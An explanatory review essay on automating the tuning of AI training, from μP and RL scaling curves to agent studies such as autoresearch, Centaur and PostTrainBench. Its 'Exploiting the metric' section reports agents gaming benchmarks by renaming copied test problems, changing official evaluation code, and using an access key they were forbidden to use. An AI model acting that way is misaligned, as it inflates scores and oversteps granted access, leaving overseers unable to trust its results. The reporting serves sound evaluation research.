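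Khatri and colleagues found several real cases of this kind:

- Small batches looked better early in training, but large batches overtook them and had a higher ceiling.
- Limiting answers to about 14,000 tokens gave faster progress at first, but a limit of 32,000 tokens eventually gave better results.
- Some choices worked in short runs and made training unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 hours.

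Extrapolating the curve can reveal such reversals when comparing early scores would not. The researchers used this method to pick the best existing techniques, which they combined in a recipe called ScaleRL. They then fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and correctly predicted its progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

This is a much shorter extrapolation than the one from 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters with μP. The researchers predicted the second half of a run from its first half, so the prediction took half of the run's compute. They saved more when they compared techniques, since those runs took at most 16,000 hours. The curve only predicts how well a recipe will do after somebody has proposed it and trained it for a while, and it does not suggest any settings.

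Testing a technique on a single model can mislead, as one example from ScaleRL shows. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer reduces the mismatch, and in an early version of the recipe this raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. In the finished recipe it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, so a developer who had tested the finished recipe only on the smaller model would have had good reason to leave it out.

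Later studies have found more limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One formula predicts steady gains for each doubling of compute, and the other predicts a plateau. Both described those steps well. Over the next 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute, the run trained only on mathematics followed the first formula more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the second predicts. Predictions for mathematics tests were consistently good, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Khatri and colleagues had mainly measured success on problems similar to the training problems, which may explain why their results look more regular.

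*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted formulas for the best hyperparameters and tested them on runs with 10 to 100 times more compute. It argues that no such formulas exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models and curve-fitting programs to forecast the rest of a training run from its records. Both methods had difficulty predicting rewards in reinforcement learning. Language models trained on public runs did worse than a forecast that the reward would stay the same, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

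### What a theory removes from the tuning problem

These results weaken the argument that tuning requires general intelligence, at least for the numerical settings of pretraining. They count mainly against its weak form, because μP and fitted formulas greatly reduce the compute per trial, and anyone can apply them once they exist. For example, a simple program can divide a learning rate by 32 without any understanding of neural networks.

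However, people found the rules. The inventors of μP analysed infinitely wide networks. Li and colleagues fitted Step Law with ordinary statistics, but first they had to notice a problem with the usual training schedule, which lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. When the peak is high, the final rate is too high as well, which makes high peaks look worse than they are. Li and colleagues used a fixed low final rate instead, and they suggest that the usual schedule had distorted several earlier formulas. According to the argument, this kind of diagnosis is what people contribute.

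Finding such rules may not require general intelligence. Step Law came mostly from a huge grid of trials, and a program could run the grid and fit the formula if someone gave it the right variables. μP worked for years even though its explanation was largely wrong for most of training, so testing the rule mattered more than understanding it. A program might have found the same rule by trying different powers of the width on small networks, if someone had thought of giving each layer its own rule.

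Researchers also need new rules whenever the training pipeline changes. Mixture-of-experts models required an extension of μP, QK-Norm removed much of the reason for using μP, and reinforcement learning still has no rule that works as broadly as μP. An AI that could only apply published rules would have to wait for people to find new ones. An AI that could find new rules itself would still need some large runs to check them, as human researchers do.

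## Language-model agents compared with search algorithms

A language-model agent can change any line of the training code, not just settings that somebody has listed, and it can use what it learned about neural networks from its own training text. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let such an agent work autonomously on a small training script in a project called autoresearch. Several groups have since compared such agents with the older search algorithms.

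### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy gave a language-model agent a 630-line Python file that defines and trains a small language model. In each experiment, the agent changed the file, trained the model for a fixed time and kept the change if the validation score improved. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and the larger model had 24 layers. The time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

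The transfer to a larger model is the most convincing part of this result. With 700 attempts, some of the 20 changes probably scored well by chance, and a second model provides an independent test. However, the 11% gain comes from all 20 changes together, so some of them may contribute nothing.

Kahn points out that the agent adjusted a much smaller model, not itself. Karpathy expects AI companies to go further by having swarms of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". That plan works only to the extent that results from small training runs carry over to large ones.

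Some critics replied that Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The agent does run the familiar outer loop, with a language model as the search strategy, but no earlier search space contained every possible edit to a 630-line program. An 11% gain doesn't show which approach works better, since a search algorithm might have gained as much in the same computing time. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, lists autoresearch among anecdotes about autonomous contributions to AI research (METR, 2026).

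### Nine methods on the same script

Ferreira and colleagues made the missing comparison in the same study that tested TPE and CMA-ES. They gave each of nine methods three 24-hour runs on Karpathy's script, starting from his default score of about 0.991. Four were search algorithms: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a relative of Bayesian optimization that predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Another four relied on a language model:

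- In two versions of LLAMBO, the language model acts as the surrogate and predicts how well candidate settings will do.
- A *restricted agent* reads the results of earlier trials and proposes values for the 14 settings.
- A *code-editing agent* rewrites the training file, as in autoresearch.

The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The table gives the average best score and its standard deviation over the three runs. Lower scores are better.

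| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Restricted agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
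| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

With Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the restricted agent did worse than random search and barely improved on the default settings. Its successive proposals were only about a seventh as far apart as TPE's, so it stayed near its starting point for the full 24 hours.

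Editing the code worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent reached 0.9770, compared with 0.9768 for TPE. That gap is about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, too small to show which is better. The agent could change anything in the file, while TPE could change only 14 settings, but the extra freedom brought no measurable advantage. Weaker models often couldn't use that freedom at all. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87% to 94% of the code-editing trials failed, nearly always because the edited script crashed for reasons other than running out of memory.

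The set-up favoured the language models because the 24 hours did not include the time they took to write their proposals. It also held them back, because they had no tools and could not look up papers, whereas Karpathy's agent had internet access.

### Trials that ran out of memory

Ferreira and colleagues capped memory use at 80 gigabytes, and any trial that needed more crashed. They conclude that avoiding these crashes matters more than trying varied settings.

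The paper's results only weakly support this conclusion. Each crashed trial ended in less than 30 seconds, so it used little of the 24 hours. Although 56% of random search's 568 trials crashed, about 250 succeeded, compared with about 280 for TPE. The restricted agent almost never crashed but had the worst score in the table, while SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and scored close to TPE. Where the successful trials were in the search space apparently mattered more than how many trials crashed.

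Ferreira and colleagues also see the crashes as a sign that small and mid-sized language models lose track of earlier trials. LLAMBO's original design shows the language model every failure, yet 48% of its trials still ran out of memory. The Optuna version is poor evidence of this because it hides failed trials from the part that predicts scores.

In code editing, the crash rate was lower for more capable models. Ferreira and colleagues report on their project page that it was 19% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 12% for one with 27 billion, 5% for Opus 4.6 and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models seem to have been better at predicting from the code that a design won't fit into memory, which is a modest form of diagnosis.

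### How Centaur works

CMA-ES keeps good records but has no knowledge of neural networks, and language models have the opposite strengths. Centaur therefore gives the language model access to the search algorithm's records. The state of CMA-ES is easy to put into a prompt. It consists of the centre of its current distribution, which is itself a configuration, a number for the overall width, and a covariance matrix, a table that records which settings should change together. Each trial goes as follows:

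1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its distribution.
2. In about 70% of trials, Centaur runs this configuration unchanged.
3. In the other 30%, the language model receives the proposal, the state of CMA-ES, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It may propose something else, and it nearly always does.
4. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result, even if the language model chose the settings.

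In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed batches of 133,143 tokens and long-range attention throughout the network. The language model changed the batch size to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur got the best result in the study, but it is unclear how much the language model's knowledge contributed. In the run with that example, the language model proposed 88 of 275 trials and found 6 of the 24 improvements. Its trials set a new record 7% of the time, compared with 10% for CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES's search distribution to a better region. A model with 0.8 billion parameters did as well in this role as one with 27 billion, and scores became much worse when the language model controlled 80% of the trials. None of the nine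 methods replaced the language model's changes with random ones, which would have been a useful control.

### More runs and newer models

Three runs per method are too few to settle differences this small. In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more runs and tested two further Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With eight runs, TPE now averaged 0.9755. Centaur with Opus 4.6 also had eight runs, and the other combinations had five:

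| Method | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted agent | 0.9757 | 0.9752 | 0.9764 |
| Code-editing agent | 0.9753 | 0.9790 | 0.9800 |
| Centaur | 0.9738 | 0.9764 | 0.9780 |

The restricted agent's results changed the most. It lost to random search with Qwen3.5-27B, but it does about as well as TPE with the Claude models. Apart from its tests of Centaur, the original paper used only small and mid-sized language models within the fixed search space. It found no gain from increasing model size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, so anyone extrapolating from that result would have badly underestimated the larger models.

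Centaur's lead, however, did not carry over to the other two models. With Opus 4.6, its average is still 0.0017 better than TPE's (p = 0.055). If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this consistent would appear in about one comparison in 18. But the researchers compared nine combinations with TPE, and if those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. They acknowledge that they don't know why this combination did best, and that five runs are too few to distinguish a difference between models from luck.

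The choice of language model matters much more on some tasks than on others. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) had 12 models tune a range of training programs by proposing one trial after another. Their scores ranged from 75.6 to 80.1 when they tuned the pretraining of a language model, and from 19.2 to 55.9 when they tuned an unusual type of image classifier. None scored above 2.1 when tuning the training of a network to tell odd counts from even ones, although several other tasks produced scores near 100.

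### An agent in charge of a Bayesian optimizer

In Centaur, a search algorithm runs the search and sometimes queries a language model. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles with an agent called Sara, which runs the search and uses a Bayesian optimization program as a tool. Before each trial, Sara can get the surrogate model's predictions, request candidate configurations, narrow the ranges or switch acquisition functions, all without using up a trial. It then runs the suggested configuration, a modified version of it or one of its own.

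The researchers tested Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, both newer than the models in the earlier study, and ran every method ten times. Three of the tasks came from LCBench, a collection of neural-network tuning problems, and the language models received a description of the training set-up. The researchers measured the remaining gap between each method's score and the best known score. On the Dionis dataset, the gap was 3.0 for Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization program, compared with 2.6 for Sara with Opus 4.8 and 2.4 with GPT 5.5. Sara also finished slightly ahead of Ax on the other two datasets.

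The difference was larger early in the search. Sara and LLAMBO both started with the kind of settings an experienced practitioner would try first, while Ax needed several trials to find that region. Most of this advantage disappeared in the later trials. LLAMBO finished about level with Sara on two of the datasets but well behind on Dionis.

Centaur did badly in these tests. Its gap on Dionis was 15.6, larger than the 12.5 for a method that spreads its trials evenly over the search space. Brunzema and colleagues suspect that Centaur starts too slowly because it begins with several steps of plain CMA-ES. Together with the results for newer models, this makes it doubtful that Centaur's success on Karpathy's script generalizes.

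The researchers also ran tests without a description, using mathematical functions with renamed variables and shifted solutions to make them hard to recognize. LLAMBO finished far behind Ax, while Sara, which could still consult the surrogate, roughly matched Ax. In a version of Sara that could run its own code but not consult the surrogate, the language model sometimes still identified the textbook function from its scores and used what it knew about that function. On randomly generated functions, which can't appear in any training text, the version with the surrogate was clearly better in 12 and 16 dimensions.

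These comparisons come from Sara's developers, who found that the wording of the prompt affected the results. The agent sometimes left everything to the optimizer unless the prompt told it to make its own decisions.

The comparison with agents is further evidence that tuning numerical settings does not require general intelligence. On Karpathy's script, TPE does about as well as the strongest agents tested. Search algorithms also matched the code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B in about a quarter of the training time. Broad knowledge saves trials at the start if the agent receives a useful description, as the weak form of the argument predicts. On these tasks the saving was far too small to make simple search impractical, though a few saved trials could matter a great deal if each one took a month.

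### Li's 10,469 experiments

The case for agents should be stronger when they can choose network structures. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) studied two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that designed programs to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. Each program combined a pretrained network (the backbone), which turns video frames into lists of numbers, with a smaller network (the encoder), which learns to interpret them. The agents chose among six backbones, five encoders and a range of training settings, and completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days.

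Li's main result is that architecture explains 94% of the variance in the scores after the last bug fix. To calculate this, Li grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder and computed

η² = (variation between group averages) / (total variation).

The backbone and the encoder account for 94% of the variance in scores (η² = 0.94), and the other settings account for the remaining 6%. Li takes this as evidence that the agents were searching for architectures and not merely adjusting numerical settings.

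That doesn't follow, because η² depends mainly on the available options. If a list contains one excellent backbone and several poor ones, η² will be high even for configurations drawn at random. In Li's own check on a second set of videos, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 random configurations, with no agent involved.

The figure also depends on how often the agents tried each combination. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the figure fell to 50%. Most of the effect comes from the backbone. Among experiments that used the best one, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Other researchers had already trained V-JEPA 2 on video, while most of the other backbones on the list had been trained on still images. Choosing it for a video task was sensible, but a small step compared with designing a network. The agents went beyond the list once, when they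 combined three backbones. They tried more than 50 variants, and the best one ranked tenth.

Li also compared the agents with search algorithms, using average precision, which measures how reliably a program ranks collisions above harmless clips (1 is perfect). After 50 experiments the agents had reached 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. This comparison favored the agents, because Li started the count after the last bug fix, when they had already completed more than 7,000 experiments, while random search started from nothing. TPE and a second random search both reached about 0.987, but they drew only from configurations that the agents had already tried. Li rightly warns that this pool was already full of good configurations, so the result doesn't show that TPE is better than the agents.

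Li's scores are hard to reconcile. Li gives 0.9245 as the best average precision of the whole campaign, yet in the comparison with random search the agents had already reached 0.985 after 50 experiments. The higher scores may come from a different part of the data, since the system computed both validation and test scores, but Li describes 0.9245 as a validation score and doesn't explain the difference. The gap between the agents and random search may be real within that comparison, but it can't be combined with the 0.9245 result.

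Li attributes most of the improvement over the whole campaign to fixing bugs in the software. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 within three days in late February as four bugs were found. One bug had caused the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Another made it ignore the loss function the agents had requested.

The agents could repair crashes, and 52 of 64 automatic fixes worked on the first attempt. But the silent faults affected about 9,000 experiments before people tracked them down. This supports the idea that tuning a real system takes diagnosis, and that people still supplied some of it. It doesn't show that the language models couldn't have diagnosed the faults, because the agents wrote configuration files and had no way to check whether the program applied them.

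Li, the paper's only author, gives a contact address at Orze, the software that ran the agents. An independent replication would be useful, ideally one that gives random search and the agents the same starting information.

### Structural changes to a language model

Two later papers report structural improvements on Karpathy's task. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a team of agents with the single agent of autoresearch. The team took 34 experiments to lower the score from 0.998 to 0.978, and the single agent took 65. When both started from the team's best version, the single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The team's first improvement was a change to the order of query-key normalization (QK-Norm), which the single agent never proposed. Trying a wider range of ideas apparently helped more than running further trials of the same kind.

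*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a much larger gain. A language model working alone first enlarged the network, then added a sparse memory and rebalanced the rest of the network around it. Its score levelled off at about 0.956. Adding a Bayesian surrogate model to estimate the value of each candidate again helped, lowering the score to 0.934. Ferreira and colleagues' best average with the 14 original settings was 0.974. Differences in hardware and computing time could account for part of the gap, but it suggests that structural changes can bring gains that no search over a fixed list of settings would find.

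Agents look weaker when compared with human progress. NanoGPT-Bench is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover with a fixed amount of compute. In May 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 9.3% of that progress recovered. According to backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, the agents, including autoresearch, mostly tuned hyperparameters. METR considers contests like the speedrun useful because they resemble real AI research and allow a direct comparison with people over time.

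These agents can try structural changes that nobody has listed in advance, as ASI-Arch did, and they too depend on language models with broad knowledge. The low score on NanoGPT-Bench suggests that agents in early 2026 could make useful structural changes but were far from replacing the people who usually make them.

People chose the metric in all of these tests. The closest to an exception was a demonstration by Brunzema and colleagues, in which an instructor changed the goal halfway through a search. Their agent, Sara, had been looking for the best model within a compute limit when the instructor asked for the whole trade-off between compute and quality. Sara then made compute a second objective and reused all the earlier trials.

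## Tests of agents that run a whole training pipeline

The agents in the last section mostly worked on a single training script. Running a whole pipeline also involves choosing the training data, the training methods and the order in which to use them. The largest tests of agents doing this work cover post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions rather than just continue text.

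### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a pretrained model, a benchmark to improve it on and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agents had internet access but received no starter code, training data or hyperparameters. The study used four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

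The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Part of the agent's gain probably came from better formatting of answers. Base models often give a correct answer in a form that the scorer doesn't accept, and they reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few examples.

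Human developers and the agents each had an advantage in this comparison. Developers spend thousands of processor-hours on post-training, but they want a model that is good at many things, whereas each agent trained for only one benchmark. On function calling, where a model has to write correct requests to software tools, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

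Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2% on the same benchmark, about two thirds of the way from the base models' score to the official models' score.

### Tuning within a plan and changing the plan

An average score doesn't show whether an agent chose a good plan or carried out a mediocre one well. To separate the two, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They define a strategy as the combination of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. Everything else counts as execution, including the learning rate, data format and bug fixes. Scripts and a language model labelled the training runs, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

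The agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs (2.1%). They changed the algorithm 35 times, the data source 38 times and the stages once. Their first choice was nearly always some form of supervised fine-tuning, and the form depended more on the agent than on the task. Where the researchers could identify the initial strategy, Claude Code updated all of the model's parameters in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases, OpenAI's Codex CLI trained only a small set of parameters, which takes less memory.

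The 2.1% figure is probably too low, because the researchers could compare data sources in only 1,401 of the transitions. The data source changed in 38 of those, or 2.7%, so changes of strategy were still rare.

Keeping to a plan is no fault if the plan is good. Lim and colleagues therefore split the shortfall of a run that never leaves its first strategy, s₁, into two parts:

V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V].

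V is the best score in the run, V\*(s₁) is the best score possible with the run's strategy, and V\* is the best score possible with any strategy. Suppose a run scores 40%, its strategy could have reached 55%, and the best strategy could have reached 70%. Poor execution then accounts for 15 points of the shortfall, and the choice of strategy accounts for the other 15.

Nobody knows V\* or V\*(s₁) for a real task, so the formula can't show which part is larger. The next experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that execution leaves more room for improvement than they believe. Opus 4.6 post-trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on three of the benchmarks and closed 48.6% of the gap to the official version. When the researchers gave Opus a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that evaluated the trained models, it closed 75.1% of the gap without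 changing its strategy, so much of the original shortfall must have come from execution. The researchers also could not verify any training in about a third of the 1,338 runs, which does not fit well with their description of the agents as reliable executors.

Some of the most valuable work on execution was diagnosis. In one run on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, an agent based on GLM-5.2 corrected a setting that cut answers off after 2,048 tokens. The two models it had trained solved one and two problems before the correction, and seven each afterwards. The argument about tuning depends on people doing this kind of diagnosis, but here a language model did it without help.

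### Getting an agent to change its plan

The second agent in the experiment by Lim and colleagues also gave advice. In one run per benchmark, the main agent followed all 22 of its suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy. Many of these were repeats. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The main agent wrote a script for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 versions with supervised fine-tuning.

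The researchers then took one completed run on each benchmark and resumed it from a point partway through with a new instruction. In one version they told the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in another they named a different strategy, which involved reinforcement learning in all three cases.

| Continuation | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
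| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told which strategy to try | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The middle row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its GSM8K score comes from 150 questions and its AIME score from one attempt per problem instead of eight. Still, the agent kept to supervised fine-tuning every time the researchers only asked it to reconsider. When they named a new strategy, the agent carried it out competently. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent does not decide on its own to abandon a plan.

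This is thin evidence for such a general conclusion. There was only one run per benchmark, and the researchers picked the branching points and the alternatives after the runs had finished. The GSM8K run was also unusually poor. With the same journal, library and adviser, the agent averaged 77.3% in three other runs without human guidance, well above the 65.2% it reached with guidance here. On HumanEval, the unguided average was 62.8%, the same as the guided run. The human instruction improved weak runs, but it did not raise their scores above the agent's unguided average.

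A fixed procedure can also make an agent try other strategies. The system in *TrainExplorer* starts with a planning agent that searches a library of more than 300 research papers and lists suitable methods. Other agents then change one component of the pipeline at a time to isolate the effect of each change. The system changed the training objective or the data source in 37.5% of transitions, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. When both used GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench and Claude Code scored 31.7%. In tests on one base model, the system's score fell by 5.3 points without the planning stage and by 3.6 points without the requirement to change one component at a time.

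The system also chose its final models by their evaluation scores during the search, so some of its gain may not carry over to new questions. But if the result holds up, the reluctance to change plans looks more like a habit than a limit that only general intelligence could remove, because even a crude program can switch methods by trying each one on a list. Someone has to supply that list, though, and here it came from papers about methods that other researchers had already tested.

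Other projects also try to change the habit. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, describes Metaⁿ, which adds layers that inspect the work of the layers below and give strategic advice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) proposes generating many post-training tasks and using the agents' records to teach the language model itself the skill. That approach could eventually test the strong form of the argument.

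### Research questions without a score

An agent can use a benchmark score to see when its plan is failing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without one. It used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through its parameters. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of language-model use and access to GPUs for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

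The agents did all of the engineering, although most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

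The failures came after the first ideas, which the graders found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but used them for a paper arguing that detectors built on the model's internal workings have no advantage.

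This did not change even though a subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The main agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. In post-training, the agents similarly reacted to poor results with small adjustments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a dataset with real changes over time, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its solution.

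The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents had no way to report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards papers with negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. An AI that can't write a good conference paper in six days might still be able to tune a pipeline, because a score can guide much of that work, so the results matter most for steps where nobody has defined a score.

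### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all of these tests, the agent itself stayed the same. Self-modifying agents, by contrast, modify their own scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organizes its work. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews several such systems and finds that the Darwin Gödel Machine provides the most direct evidence of improvement.

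This system starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

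The agents invented useful structural changes that nobody had listed in advance, such as reading parts of files instead of whole ones, trying again after producing an empty patch, and writing several solutions and choosing between them. Self-modification contributed to the result, since a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same reached only 39%. Some of the changes also helped on a second benchmark, Polyglot, where the best agent from SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks and the original agent solved 14.2%.

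However, the Darwin Gödel Machine did not train its underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it never had to choose a learning rate, a data mixture or an order of training stages. People also fixed the benchmarks and the rules for choosing agents from the archive. The system has feedback that PostTrainBench lacks, because an improved agent makes the next improvement, but it does not test the hyperparameter tuning that the argument is about.

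The essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes SIA, a system that at each step either rewrites the scaffold or trains the language model further. On a legal classification task in Chinese, changes to the scaffold alone reached 50%, and adding training raised this to 70%. A fixed program scored the results. The essay cites a warning from SIA's developers that a system optimized in both ways may do well on that scorer and badly on anything it doesn't measure.

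### Exploiting the metric

PostTrainBench documents examples of this problem. Rank and colleagues had a language model check the agents' code for rule violations and gave flagged runs the base model's score. Opus 4.6, the best agent, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, including 8 times on HumanEval. In one case it put test problems into the training data, adding "_custom" to the function names but leaving the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. Training on such data can raise the score without making the model better at programming.

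The agents often knew the rules they broke. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI access key it had received for another purpose. After hours of failed training, it used the key to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect the rule was no longer in the text available to the model by then.

They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, but their own results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came second with 21.6% and received no flags. Lim and colleagues did find similar rule-breaking in a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which changed the official evaluation code in some preliminary runs. They used the older Opus 4.6 for their main experiments because of contamination and erratic results in newer models.

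Even an agent that follows every rule can rely on a misleading metric. In one run that Lim and colleagues describe, an agent tried to improve a model's creative writing with preference optimization. The model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from 71.3% to 72.7%, but a separate measure of its writing fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Another agent judged its models on 20 to 50 programming questions at a time and overestimated how well they would do on the full test.

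### Whether the metric requires general intelligence

Protecting a metric from gaming is closer to ordinary engineering than choosing the metric is. Developers can keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach, hold back some of the test questions, and search the training data for copies of test questions. A language model already did part of this work for PostTrainBench. Nothing suggests that a model that does this checking needs to be competent in most domains, although it may need to be about as inventive as the agent it checks.

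Choosing a metric seems to require broader competence, because deciding whether a successor has improved takes some understanding of every kind of work it is meant to do. People picked the benchmarks in all of these tests, and the agents did best relative to human developers on function calling, where the goal was narrow and easy to check. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also shows how hard it is to judge quality without a score. The AI reviews contained many of the graders' criticisms but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated both kinds alike. When the reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

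On the other hand, if an AI reviewer can find most of the important faults in a paper, judging research may be easier to automate than doing it. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. They also found no significant attempts to deceive the reviewers. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them, which suggests that exploiting the metric is not inevitable. A reward model can also judge answers without general intelligence, although it depends on judgements from people who have it.

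General intelligence alone might not solve the problem either. An agent that renames copied test problems appears to have some grasp of the difference between a high score and a better model, yet it still pursues the score. An AGI that behaved the same way could be excellent at diagnosing failed runs and choosing training methods, but people would still have to check what it was optimizing.

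## What AI developers report about their own training work

In most experiments so far, agents worked on small models, but at AI companies they help train their own successors. Nearly all figures on this work come from the companies, which report that agents do much of the engineering around training but publish very little about who or what chooses the hyperparameters.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

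In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's language model, Gemini, repeatedly rewrites a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. People supply the first program and the evaluator.

DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve reports that the system sped up part of the software Google uses to train Gemini. Training a large network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and the processor splits each large matrix into tiles that fit into its fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by its measured running time. The developers collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half. The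 new rule made the targeted operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, so a large speedup there had a small effect on the total.

Tile size, like learning rate, is chosen before training, but it is much easier to tune because it affects how fast the computer works and leaves the trained model essentially the same. Developers can therefore test a tile size in the time the matrix multiplication takes, without training a model. DeepMind's developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

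### Anthropic's speed-up task

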